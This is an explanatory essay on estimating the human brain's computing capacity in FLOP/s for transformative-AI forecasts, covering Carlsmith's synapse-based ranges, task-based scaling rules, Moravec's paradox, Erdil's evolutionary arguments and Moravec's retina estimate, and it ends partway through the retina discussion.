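# Which Tasks Should Set Brain-Equivalent Compute in Forecasts of Transformative AI

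## Using the brain to estimate how much compute AI needs

Brain-based forecasting is a family of methods for predicting when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much computing the human brain does, works out when people will be able to afford machines of that scale, and treats that date as a guide to when AI could match human performance. Several forecasters have applied the approach to transformative AI, which is, roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But brains and computers are good at different things. A cheap calculator beats any brain at multiplication, while computer scientists needed decades to build a program that could reliably pick out a cat in a photograph. Forecasters who compare brains and machines on different tasks can therefore arrive at very different estimates of how much computing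 the brain does.

### FLOP, running compute and training compute

The usual unit of computing is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format akin to scientific notation. FLOP measure the amount of computing, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure its rate. The notation 1e14 means a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For scale, Carlsmith (2020) cites two machines of the time in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). A V100, a chip popular for AI work, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 1e14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, cost about $1 billion and performed about 4e17 FLOP/s.

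Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished AI system needs to operate. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to produce the system, and it is usually far more than the system uses when run once. ResNet-152, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Training takes so much compute because it consists largely of running the system on many examples and adjusting it along the way. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played about five million games of Go against itself during training.

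The compute needed to train a system therefore rises with the compute needed to run it. If a system takes ten times as much compute to run, training it on the same number of examples takes about ten times as much too, and larger systems often need more examples. A forecaster can therefore use the brain's running compute to estimate training compute, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra did in her 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors.

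Besides FLOP/s, a computer needs enough memory and fast enough data transfer. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing the strengths of its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory. He did not have that much, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and data transfer are adequate, so a real computer with the same FLOP/s could still fall short.

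### Why forecasters turn to the brain

Nobody knows how to work out how many FLOP/s a job such as reviewing a scientific paper requires from a description of the job. But the human brain does that job, and it is the one system known to do every kind of human cognitive work. If a forecaster can express the brain's activity in FLOP/s, the result is an amount of compute that is, in principle, enough for all of that work.

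The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of this type by estimating when computer hardware would equal the brain. The standard objection is that hardware is useless without the right software, which may be very hard to write. Both men recognized this and offered further arguments in response. Machine learning changes the objection somewhat, because training uses compute and data to produce software that programmers would not know how to write by hand. A forecast that includes the compute needed for training therefore accounts for part of the software problem, but only by assuming which abilities a given amount of training will produce.

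Brain-equivalent compute is the amount of compute that a forecaster thinks is enough to run an AI that matches the human brain on a particular set of tasks. People often don't say which tasks they mean.

### Counting synapses

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than thirty experts, estimated the brain's computing in four ways and put most weight on counting its parts. Neurons (nerve cells) signal each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the sending cell to junctions called synapses, where it raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving cell fires its own spike. The estimate based on counting parts multiplies three quantities.

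| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP to reproduce the effect of one spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

Carlsmith's spike rate is lower than the one in many earlier estimates, some of which assumed 100 per second, mainly because spikes take so much energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. The high figure of 100 covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for complications such as learning, which changes the strengths of synapses over time.

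Besides modeling synapses, a simulation must compute when each neuron fires. The brain has about 1e11 neurons, and simulations commonly update each one a thousand or more times a second, even when nothing has happened to it. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model's detail, this adds another 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that learning needs at most the same amount again. He leaves the overall range at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s because adding three such rough estimates would suggest more precision than they have.

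The range could be too low. Even at one FLOP per update, a faithful model would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s if it had to update every synapse each millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives. One research group needed a sizeable artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 1e21 FLOP/s.

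The estimate could also be much too high. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the same method to the V100, a chip whose capacity is known. It has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 clock cycles per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 1e14. The count is 200,000 times too high because transistors are the wrong level at which to count, and nobody yet knows whether synapses are the right level in a brain. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower numbers more convincing than the reasons for higher ones.

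Two of Carlsmith's other methods also treat the brain as a whole. One uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The brain, running on 20 watts at body temperature, can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation, then matching the brain takes at most about 7e21 FLOP/s. Only some of the physicists and other experts he consulted were confident in those premises. The other method compares how fast brains and computers move information and infers the brain's computing power from that. Its estimates range from 1e14 FLOP/s or less to 3e17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith had not checked any of them.

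Carlsmith thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are one person's judgement about unsettled science. He adds that his choice of experts may have biased the estimates downward.

### What a working example can show

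That judgement concerns how much compute would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge across its river, and the only example it has is an old brick bridge. If the townspeople count 100,000 bricks in the old bridge, they know that 100,000 are enough, but they don't know how few would do. In Coefficient Giving's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith notes that the smallest adequate amount of compute could be lower than all his estimates.

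The number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the human brain is undefined until someone specifies the task. Similarly, we could estimate how many bricks would probably be enough to do the job of a steel bridge's girders, but we couldn't say how many bricks are equivalent to the bridge without knowing what the bricks are for. Carlsmith avoids this problem by looking for FLOP/s budgets big enough for any cognitive task a brain can perform, regardless of the minimum needed for a particular task.

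### From one task to the whole brain

A brain has the same number of synapses whether its owner is reading, catching a ball or adding up a bill, but the compute a machine needs to take over depends heavily on the task. This suggests basing the estimate on particular tasks, which is the last of Carlsmith's four methods. A forecaster finds a task that a machine already does as well as a person, sees how much compute the machine uses, and scales that up according to how much of the brain the task occupies. The result is the implied whole-brain compute for that task.

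implied whole-brain compute = (FLOP/s a machine needs for human-level performance on the task) ÷ (share of the brain that the task uses)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program reads handwritten addresses as well as a postal clerk does and runs at 1e11 FLOP/s, and that reading addresses uses 1% of the clerk's brain. Dividing 1e11 by 0.01 gives an estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A second program plans the delivery round as well as the clerk does but needs only 1e7 FLOP/s, and planning the round uses 10% of the clerk's brain. This gives an estimate of 1e8 FLOP/s for the same brain, which is lower by a factor of 100,000. A computer with 1e8 FLOP/s could plan the round but could not run the address reader, which needs 1e11 FLOP/s.

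An error in either term of the formula carries over into the result. The machine's FLOP/s may be too high, because engineers rarely find the most efficient program first, or too low, because the machine matches people on a test but fails outside it. The share of the brain is harder to estimate, partly because it depends on whether one counts neurons, mass or energy. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that matters for movement, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and uses less than 10% of its energy. A task that used only the cerebellum could therefore count as using most of the brain or only about a tenth of it. Most tasks also have no region to themselves, because signals of many kinds mix throughout the cortex. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and is unsure whether such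 questions have answers.

### Three rules for choosing the task

The postal clerk's two figures would differ even with perfect measurements, so a forecaster who needs one number would have to choose which task to base it on. There are three candidate rules for making that choice.

The efficiency rule tells forecasters to use a task that the brain does efficiently. The reasoning is that the brain wastes most of the capacity it uses on an inefficient task, so its performance on that task is a poor guide to how much capacity it has. Carlsmith reasons this way when he writes that recognising predators or food seems a better test of the brain's potential than multiplying large numbers or playing board games, for which the brain was not optimised. Forecasters who follow the rule need an independent way to tell which tasks the brain does efficiently, because the argument is circular if the only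 sign of efficiency is a high implied whole-brain compute.

The economic rule bases the compute estimate on the work AI would have to do to transform the economy, and ignores everything else the brain can do. It closely fits forecasts of economic change because they are forecasts about that work. The rule may also require less compute than matching the whole brain. Carlsmith expects that many tasks, perhaps including language processing and scientific reasoning, do not need all of it, though he doubts that leaving out the unneeded parts would reduce the estimate by as much as a factor of ten. But the formula requires a machine that already does the task at human level, so a forecaster cannot fully apply the rule until part of the forecast has come true.

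The maximum rule uses the task that needs the most running compute on a machine. Unlike the efficiency rule, it depends only on the machine's total compute and not on the share of the brain involved, so a small task that the brain does superbly might satisfy the efficiency rule but fall well short of the maximum. A computer that can handle the most demanding task has enough FLOP/s for all the others, which is the guarantee Carlsmith wanted. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised him, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If so, better software could not bring the maximum far below what the brain itself does. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. The rule also applies even if the most demanding task matters to no one. Carlsmith suggests neurosurgery and calligraphy as skills that might depend crucially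 on the cerebellum, and either could set the figure.

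## Why the brain may be efficient at some tasks and wasteful at others

To apply the efficiency rule, a forecaster needs evidence that the brain does a task efficiently, other than a high compute estimate for that task. Forecasters usually look to evolution for this evidence, and the best-known argument comes from Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how, in the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. The reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the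 moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

### Moravec's evolutionary argument

Moravec explained the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and repeated the explanation in the 1991 essay. Natural selection accumulates small inherited improvements over generations, so a skill that has mattered to survival for longer should have a better design. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of their brains became efficiently organised for both. Rational thought of the kind that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had thousands of times less time to improve it. Moravec describes the parts of the brain that do it as "not well organized".

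He concludes that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, in an absolute sense. People believed the opposite because every human and most animals can see and move superbly, so nobody finds it impressive, and because until computers arrived, there was nothing better at reasoning to compare people with.

The argument concerns how well the brain's tissue is organised for a task, not how much tissue the task occupies. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, illustrates this with a thought experiment. When a person calculates by hand, tens of billions of neurons in the vision and motor systems process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second and beat early computers by a factor of a million. Nobody has shown that neurons could form such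 circuits, so the trillion is only an illustration. Still, judging the brain's capacity by its speed at long multiplication would miss nearly all of it.

### How waste distorts the estimate

A little algebra shows what this does to implied whole-brain compute. Suppose the best possible program for some task needs m FLOP/s. The program that engineers have actually written needs k times as much, and the brain spends b times as much of its own capacity, measured in the same units. If the task uses a share s of the brain, the brain's true capacity C is bm/s. The forecaster doesn't know m or b, and divides the machine's FLOP/s by the share, which gives km/s. Therefore:

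implied whole-brain compute = C × (k ÷ b)

The estimate is correct when the brain and the program are equally wasteful (b = k). On a task like arithmetic, b is very large and k is close to 1, so the estimate is far too low. On a task that the brain does very well, b is close to 1, but the estimate can be too high because engineers may have written an inefficient program. If the brain wastes half its computation on some visual task (b = 2) and the best available program is a hundred times bigger than it needs to be (k = 100), the estimate is 50 times too high.

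Moravec's argument is about b only. Choosing a task the brain does efficiently keeps the brain's waste out of the estimate, but not the engineers' waste. Carlsmith considers defining the brain's FLOP/s as the compute a system would need if an engineer "as good as evolution" had built it. This would remove the problem by making k equal to b, but he finds the standard hard to define precisely, and nobody knows how to check whether a given engineering team meets it.

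### Slow and unreliable parts

Moravec also gave a reason for waste unrelated to the age of a skill. In a passage Carlsmith quotes from *Mind Children*, he wrote that neurons switch slowly and signal with limited accuracy, which rules out some solutions that are easy for computers. Neurons pass information by releasing chemicals that act on other cells. Even free-swimming bacteria have a simple form of this mechanism, and animals seem to be stuck with it. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec 2000) compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are visible only when the pool is calm. People achieve that calm imperfectly, through intense concentration, and calculate better with an abacus.

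If the material is the problem, more time might not have helped much. Animals that had needed long multiplication for hundreds of millions of years might still be bad at it. Carlsmith lists limits that evolution faced and human designers mostly don't: the brain has to fit in a skull, run on little energy, grow and maintain itself, and develop from a small genome, and evolution could never restart the design from scratch. These limits also affect skills the brain does well. A visual system can be the best that cells could manage within them and still use methods that a computer could easily beat. Selection can therefore make b low by biological standards but not by the standards of a chip, which are the ones that matter to a forecast. Carlsmith takes these limits as a reason to expect that less compute than his main estimates might be enough.

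### Erdil's two conditions

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, expects the brain to be highly optimised for a skill only if the skill is old and doing it better strongly increased an animal's chances of leaving descendants. He argues that age alone is not enough, because basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. He attributes this to weak selection for communication before human culture began to evolve quickly, since an animal that is unusually good at communicating gains little if the rest of its species is bad at it.

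Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication does not meet the condition on value, and the general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the condition on age. Language is also recent, and Erdil thinks this is why engineers built fluent chatbots before autonomous robots. He also predicts which jobs AI will take over first.

The communication example is weaker than it looks because Erdil compares bandwidth, the amount of data sent per second, and people have to send data by moving a tongue or a hand. Two brains joined by a cable might do much better with the circuits they already have. The slow part could be the mouth, in which case the example shows little about how well selection organised the brain. Some animal signals, such as mating calls, also matter a great deal to reproduction. But the general point holds without the example. Selection improves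 a skill only as far as the improvement helps an animal survive or reproduce, so an old skill that never made much difference to survival could be as badly organised as a new one.

Some evidence from elsewhere in biology suggests that old and vital processes can become very efficient. All life depends on translation, in which cells build proteins by reading genetic instructions and joining amino acids one at a time. Carlsmith cites a calculation that translation uses only about ten times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle allows, several orders of magnitude better than the best supercomputers. But this result is about energy and chemistry, and vision could be equally old and valuable without coming near such a limit.

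### What the genome can store

Erdil's argument also depends on what selection can improve. A brain with 1e14 synapses resembles an artificial neural network with 1e14 adjustable connection strengths, which would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Erdil puts this at 400 megabytes, though two bits per base pair would make it about 750. Either way, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the brain's connection strengths. The part that differs between people compresses to about 4 megabytes. Moravec had also written earlier, in *Mind Children*, that the genome could not custom-wire many of the brain's synapses.

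Small animals have genomes large enough to specify every connection between their neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which ones connect to which needs at most about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million. The human genome is only about 30 times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons.

Erdil concludes that most of what a brain knows must be learned during its owner's life. The genome can specify the brain's general layout, its rules for learning and some basic instincts. Evolution therefore selected for good ways to build and train a network, and each lifetime is a training run. He estimates that the brain performs 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, and a person lives about 1e9 seconds by the age of 30, so training one brain takes 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP.

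The argument rules out a genome that stores each connection strength separately, but not elaborate inborn structure, because a short rule can produce many connections. A foal walks within hours of birth, which leaves it very little time to learn how. So the genome could still hold a good deal of design specific to old skills, as long as that design compresses well.

Selection can also shape the rest of the body. Erdil says the skills that meet his conditions have highly optimised algorithms and supporting hardware, such as eyes and ears. He infers that the algorithms are good by comparing people with machines. When he wrote, in December 2024, the leading AI systems used at least as much compute as a brain and far more data, yet they still fell short of people on some tasks. If performance depends on compute, data and algorithms, the brain must have had better algorithms for those tasks. But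 it doesn't have better algorithms for everything. Many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do.

### Reading past selection from human variation

Nobody can directly measure how much selection a skill has undergone, so Erdil proposes using how much people differ at it as an indirect sign. He expects heavy selection to leave little variation. Genes don't make anyone's metabolism ten times as energy-efficient as other people's, but they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. On this view, if the median person and the best person have trained for the same amount of time, a large gap between them indicates that selection has barely acted on the skill.

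It would also explain why the paradox is surprising. People judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Chess therefore looks harder than language, and language harder than muscle control, but Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. He says the sign doesn't always work well and offers it as one among many.

If this test were reliable, it would be very useful, because we could apply the efficiency rule without needing a machine to test efficiency. The idea behind it is reasonable. Selection removes genetic variants that reduce fitness (an animal's success in leaving descendants), so traits closely tied to fitness should end up with little genetic variation. But the evidence depends on how one measures variation. The review article *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that heritability, the share of variation that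 comes from genes, is typically 50% or more for an animal's mature size and lowest for traits such as fertility. That seems to support Erdil. But when geneticists measure genetic variation relative to the trait's average, they typically find *more* of it in traits tied to fitness than in traits of bodily form.

Both findings can be true because fertility also varies a lot for non-genetic reasons. The relative measure, the genetic coefficient of variation, is the trait's total spread as a percentage of its average, multiplied by the square root of its heritability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that body length in some species has a spread of 4% and a heritability of 50%, while litter size has a spread of 30% and a heritability of 10%. The genetic spread is then about 2.8% of the average for length and 9.5% for litter size, so litter size has more than three times the relative genetic variation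 despite its much lower heritability.

Erdil's examples are ratios, such as one person being ten times as productive as another, so the relative measure is more relevant to his claim, and it counts against it. According to the review, geneticists still can't adequately explain why traits tied to fitness vary so much. A forecaster therefore can't assume that heavy selection makes people similar, though none of this evidence is about seeing or reasoning in particular.

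Differences in skill are also hard to measure. Equal training time across skills is almost impossible to arrange, since every sighted adult has had decades of practice at seeing and few people have had a tenth as much at mathematics. Mathematicians also get credit for being first to prove a theorem, so a small difference in ability could produce a large difference in output, while an eye chart records small differences in eyesight as small. If people differ tenfold in one skill and by 10% in another, the contrast could partly reflect how each skill is measured.

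### Whether more time produces a better design

Moravec and Erdil both assume that selection kept finding improvements long after a skill first appeared. Erdil acknowledges that extra time would add nothing if evolution reached the best design quickly, but he doubts that it did, because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is enormously valuable to bacteria grown in the drug in a laboratory, can take hundreds of generations to become predominant. At 25 years per generation, 100,000 years is only 4,000 human generations. Several useful changes could have spread one after another in that time, and more side by side, but it seems short for reorganising large parts of a brain.

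Quick convergence would weaken the argument only if it had also happened for reasoning. Even if vision reached its best design after 50 million years and then stopped improving, it would still be far ahead of an ability that has had only 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations, to evolve. For reasoning to be as efficient as vision, selection would have to have optimized it in that time, or reasoning would have to run on circuits that were already efficient.

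Erdil's other reason for thinking that more selection helps is that AI systems performed poorly at some tasks, which suggests that much better designs exist. He says this isn't decisive. The argument is also nearly circular, since the theory is supposed to explain why machines are bad at those tasks. Machines may be bad at them for other reasons, such as a lack of data from robots.

Long selection can also leave a bad design in place, because evolution can't switch to a completely different plan if every small change makes things worse. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity, not by simplifying. An old system may therefore be very good at its job and still do it in a roundabout way. Older systems are more likely to be efficient, but a forecaster can't tell from a system's age how close it is to the minimum compute its task requires.

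### One learning system for old and new skills

The more serious difficulty is that the brain may not have separate parts for old and new skills. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, proposes that more than 90% of the brain by volume exists solely to run learning algorithms that start with nothing useful stored in them. He includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a region deep in the brain), all broadly defined. These regions can learn to control the body as well as learn about the outside world. The rest of the brain doesn't learn from scratch, so his proposal allows for instincts.

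If Byrnes is right, hundreds of millions of years of selection for better vision and movement also improved the circuits that people now use to learn algebra. Erdil's genome argument also supports this view, because if the genome stores mainly a layout and some learning rules, a better learning rule could help with every skill that uses it. This is in tension with his claim that general reasoning is too new for evolution to have optimised it.

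The two views can be partly reconciled. A learning system may suit some material better than others, and natural selection could have fitted the brain's learning system to images and movements, where nearby points tend to be alike and small errors do little harm, whereas in long multiplication one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The brain also gets far more practice at seeing than at arithmetic, and even a perfectly general learning system would be better at what it had practised all day since birth than at what it had practised for an hour a week at school.

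The brain can be wasteful at arithmetic even if Byrnes is right, because arithmetic requires a long series of exact steps and the brain's parts are slow and unreliable. It is much less clear that the brain is wasteful at understanding a scientific paper or finding the fault in a design. Such work may use the same pattern recognition as vision, in which case its recent origin would tell us little about how efficiently the brain does it. Byrnes's proposal is a hypothesis, and the 90% figure describes how much tissue learns, not how well it learns any particular thing. But most of the abstract work in an economy is more like reading a paper than like multiplying, so how closely the efficiency rule and the economic rule agree depends largely on how efficient the brain is at such work.

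### Christiano's near-optimal task

Christiano expects the brain to be close to optimal at something, for a reason that does not depend on evolutionary history. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, notes from conversations with Carlsmith in 2019 and 2020, gives the full version. Suppose a machine must match the brain's usefulness across a sufficiently broad range of the tasks the brain can perform, on every input a brain might meet. Christiano argues that for at least one of those tasks and some set of inputs, the brain's method is likely to be within "an order of magnitude or two" of the most efficient method possible, and to use a substantial part of the brain's resources.

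He compares the brain to a computer from the 1960s. The machine was weak by later standards, and nobody had designed it to be optimal for any particular task, yet many of the algorithms it ran were close to optimal, such as those for sorting. Any program that sorts by comparing two items at a time needs at least about 8,530 comparisons to guarantee that it can sort 1,000 items. Merge sort, which programmers already knew in the 1960s, needs at most 8,977, so a better algorithm of this kind could reduce that maximum by only about 5%.

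Christiano's other example shows that even a crude method can be near-optimal on some inputs. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a computer receives a logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false, and must decide whether any combination makes the whole formula true. The simplest method tries every combination. There are 8 combinations for 3 variables and about 1e15 for 50, so this method soon becomes impractical. Better methods are far faster on many formulas, but not on all of them. Computer scientists broadly agree, without a proof, that trying every combination is close to the best possible method for the hardest formulas.

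He expects most algorithms to have some family of inputs like this. The brain performs a huge variety of tasks, and one can judge each by many standards and on many kinds of input, so near-optimal cases could be rare and still exist. If there were 100,000 combinations of task and input, and the brain came close to the optimum on one in a thousand, that would be a hundred cases.

That reasoning works best if the cases are fairly independent, but they might not be. Slow and inaccurate neurons could make the brain wasteful by a factor of 10,000 at everything, and then adding more tasks to the list wouldn't help. Christiano's computer didn't face this problem in the same way, because analyses of sorting algorithms count steps and ignore how long each one takes. The task must also use much of the brain, a requirement the sorting example doesn't test. A near-optimal method for a task that occupies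 a thousandth of the brain would set only a very low minimum for the total compute.

If the claim is right, it gives a rough minimum for the compute needed to do a task that the brain performs near-optimally. Suppose the brain's capacity is 1e15 FLOP/s and the task uses all of it. Even at the pessimistic end of Christiano's margin, software would need at least about 1e13 FLOP/s to do that task. If the task uses only a tenth of the brain, the minimum falls to about 1e12 FLOP/s. Christiano expects that requiring a machine to work in a brain-like way would not materially change how many FLOP/s it needs.

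The argument doesn't identify the task. It could be tracking prey through long grass, guessing a stranger's intentions from a glance, or something that people can do but never have any reason to. The argument also holds if the brain is near-optimal only on a narrow and peculiar set of inputs, rather than at the task in general. Moravec's theory, by contrast, indicates which tasks forecasters should examine, but it doesn't show that the brain performs them with close to the minimum compute.

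### Whether a task needs the whole brain

A machine that only has to do some of the brain's work might need less compute because it can leave parts out. Some evidence for this comes from the very few people born without a cerebellum. Some reports that Carlsmith cites describe people whose intelligence seems mildly affected or unaffected. Other people born without a cerebellum have impaired motor control, and their cognitive impairment can be severe. Researchers dispute whether anyone without a cerebellum is free of symptoms.

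Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, to stop severe seizures that nothing else controls. In a study of 71 such patients, IQ changed by less than 15 points between surgery and follow-up in 34 of the 53 for whom Carlsmith gives a figure. Because these patients had serious brain disease before the operation, a stable score shows that they lost little more, not that half a brain can do everything a healthy whole one can.

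Both kinds of case also show that the brain is adaptable, which makes it harder to define the share of the brain that a task uses. A person who grew up without a cerebellum may use other tissue to do what most people do with the cerebellum. A task can therefore need a smaller share of the brain than it normally occupies. Since the formula divides by that share, using the smaller figure would give a higher estimate for the whole brain.

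Leaving out parts of the brain reduces the compute estimate only a little. The cerebellum has four-fifths of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its mass, and most of those neurons have comparatively few synapses, which the main estimates count. If a forecaster dropped the cerebellum and half of everything else, about 45% of the brain by mass would remain, so the compute would fall by a little more than half. It would fall tenfold only if every neuron counted equally, which is the measure that gives the cerebellum the most weight.

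Carlsmith has other reasons for doubting a saving that large. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so it would be surprising if evolution had kept large pieces that do nothing necessary. He also expects that people could devise tasks that need most of the brain. These arguments apply only to the saving from removing whole regions. A region that a task needs may still do the work very wastefully. In hand calculation, by Moravec's account, tens of billions of neurons handle a digit a second, and better methods could save far more than a factor of ten.

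### What the arguments imply for each rule

For the efficiency rule, Moravec gives a reason to use seeing and moving, and Erdil gives a reason to exclude old skills that brought no evolutionary advantage. Neither estimates how wasteful the brain is at its best skills. A forecaster who follows the rule still has to judge both that and how wasteful the engineers' program is, and human variation is too uncertain a guide to settle the matter. The rule gives stronger grounds for rejecting arithmetic than for choosing between vision and, for example, language.

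The economic rule gives a much lower figure than the brain's full capacity only if the brain does economically important work wastefully. On Moravec's and Erdil's view it does, at least for abstract work, so a forecast that assumes machines must first match the brain's capacity could put economic change too late. If one general learning system serves both vision and science, a fair estimate from vision should carry over to science reasonably well, and the choice of rule would matter less. In either case, Carlsmith's point about brain regions implies that leaving out the cerebellum won't reduce the estimate a hundredfold, so a forecaster who expects to need that much less compute than the brain has must be counting on better methods.

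Christiano's argument supports the maximum rule most directly, and would even if Moravec were wrong about evolution. It suggests that the most demanding task needs at least roughly a hundredth of the brain's capacity, if that task uses most of the brain. But this minimum applies to a machine that can do everything, including that unknown task. A forecaster could accept the whole argument and still expect AI to do most paid work with much less capacity.

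## Estimates from tasks of seeing and hearing

If natural selection made the brain efficient at seeing and hearing, those skills should be a good guide to its computing capacity. Several researchers have used them this way, and their estimates for the whole brain range from about 1e12 to about 1e20 FLOP/s. Much of this 100-million-fold difference comes from a few choices that have little to do with vision or hearing.

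### Moravec's retina

The best-known estimate starts with the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million of them, the ganglion cells, send fibres through the optic nerve to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treats each fibre as carrying one simple measurement of one patch of the image: how brightness changes across the patch, which reveals an edge, or how it changes over time, which reveals movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection in a similar video image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Multiplying these gives the compute needed to do the retina's job:

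1e6 fibres × 100 calculations per detection × 10 detections per second = 1e9 calculations per second

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does, the whole brain performs about 1e14 calculations per second. Moravec counted computer instructions rather than FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

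Because people know what the retina is for, a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to guess how much of the tissue is working on the task. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a neuroscientist, doubts that researchers will ever assign a neat function to each small piece of the brain, because the pieces have so many connections that a signal injected into one turns up in many others. He makes an exception for the retina, which is the source of all visual input to the brain.

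Moravec's programs did only part of the retina's job, though. Carlsmith notes that the retina also anticipates the motion of objects, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. So 1e9 is probably too low for everything the retina does, but it isn't clear by how much.

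### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec scaled his retina estimate of 1e9 up to the whole brain in two ways. In the mid-1980s, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004), he multiplied it by the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina and got 1e13. For his next book he used the ratio of volumes instead, because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's, and got 1e14. Carlsmith compares these with other ways of scaling up.

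| Basis for comparison | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, in calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

The range for mass is wide because sources give different weights for the retina. Moravec used 0.02 grams, while another source gives 0.4 grams, which would reduce his estimate of 1e14 to roughly 4e12. Laboratory measurement could presumably settle the retina's weight, but choosing between the rows is harder.

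Moravec repeated the estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998), and several readers replied in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). One of them, Anders Sandberg, argued for comparing the retina and the brain by number of neurons rather than volume, because their structures are so different. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, but his own brain-to-retina ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 implies that it was too large by about the same factor.

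Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, using the same energy and materials. He therefore expected it to maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. That is a reasonable argument for preferring volume to neurons, but not for preferring volume to synapses. Using synapses would raise the estimate to as much as 1e15, although Carlsmith wasn't sure where the published count of the retina's synapses came from.

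### Whether the retina is typical

Sandberg also objected that the retina is highly optimised, so it may not represent the rest of the brain. It is also flat, whereas the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. In his reply in the *Peer Commentary*, Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computer programs to compare it with.

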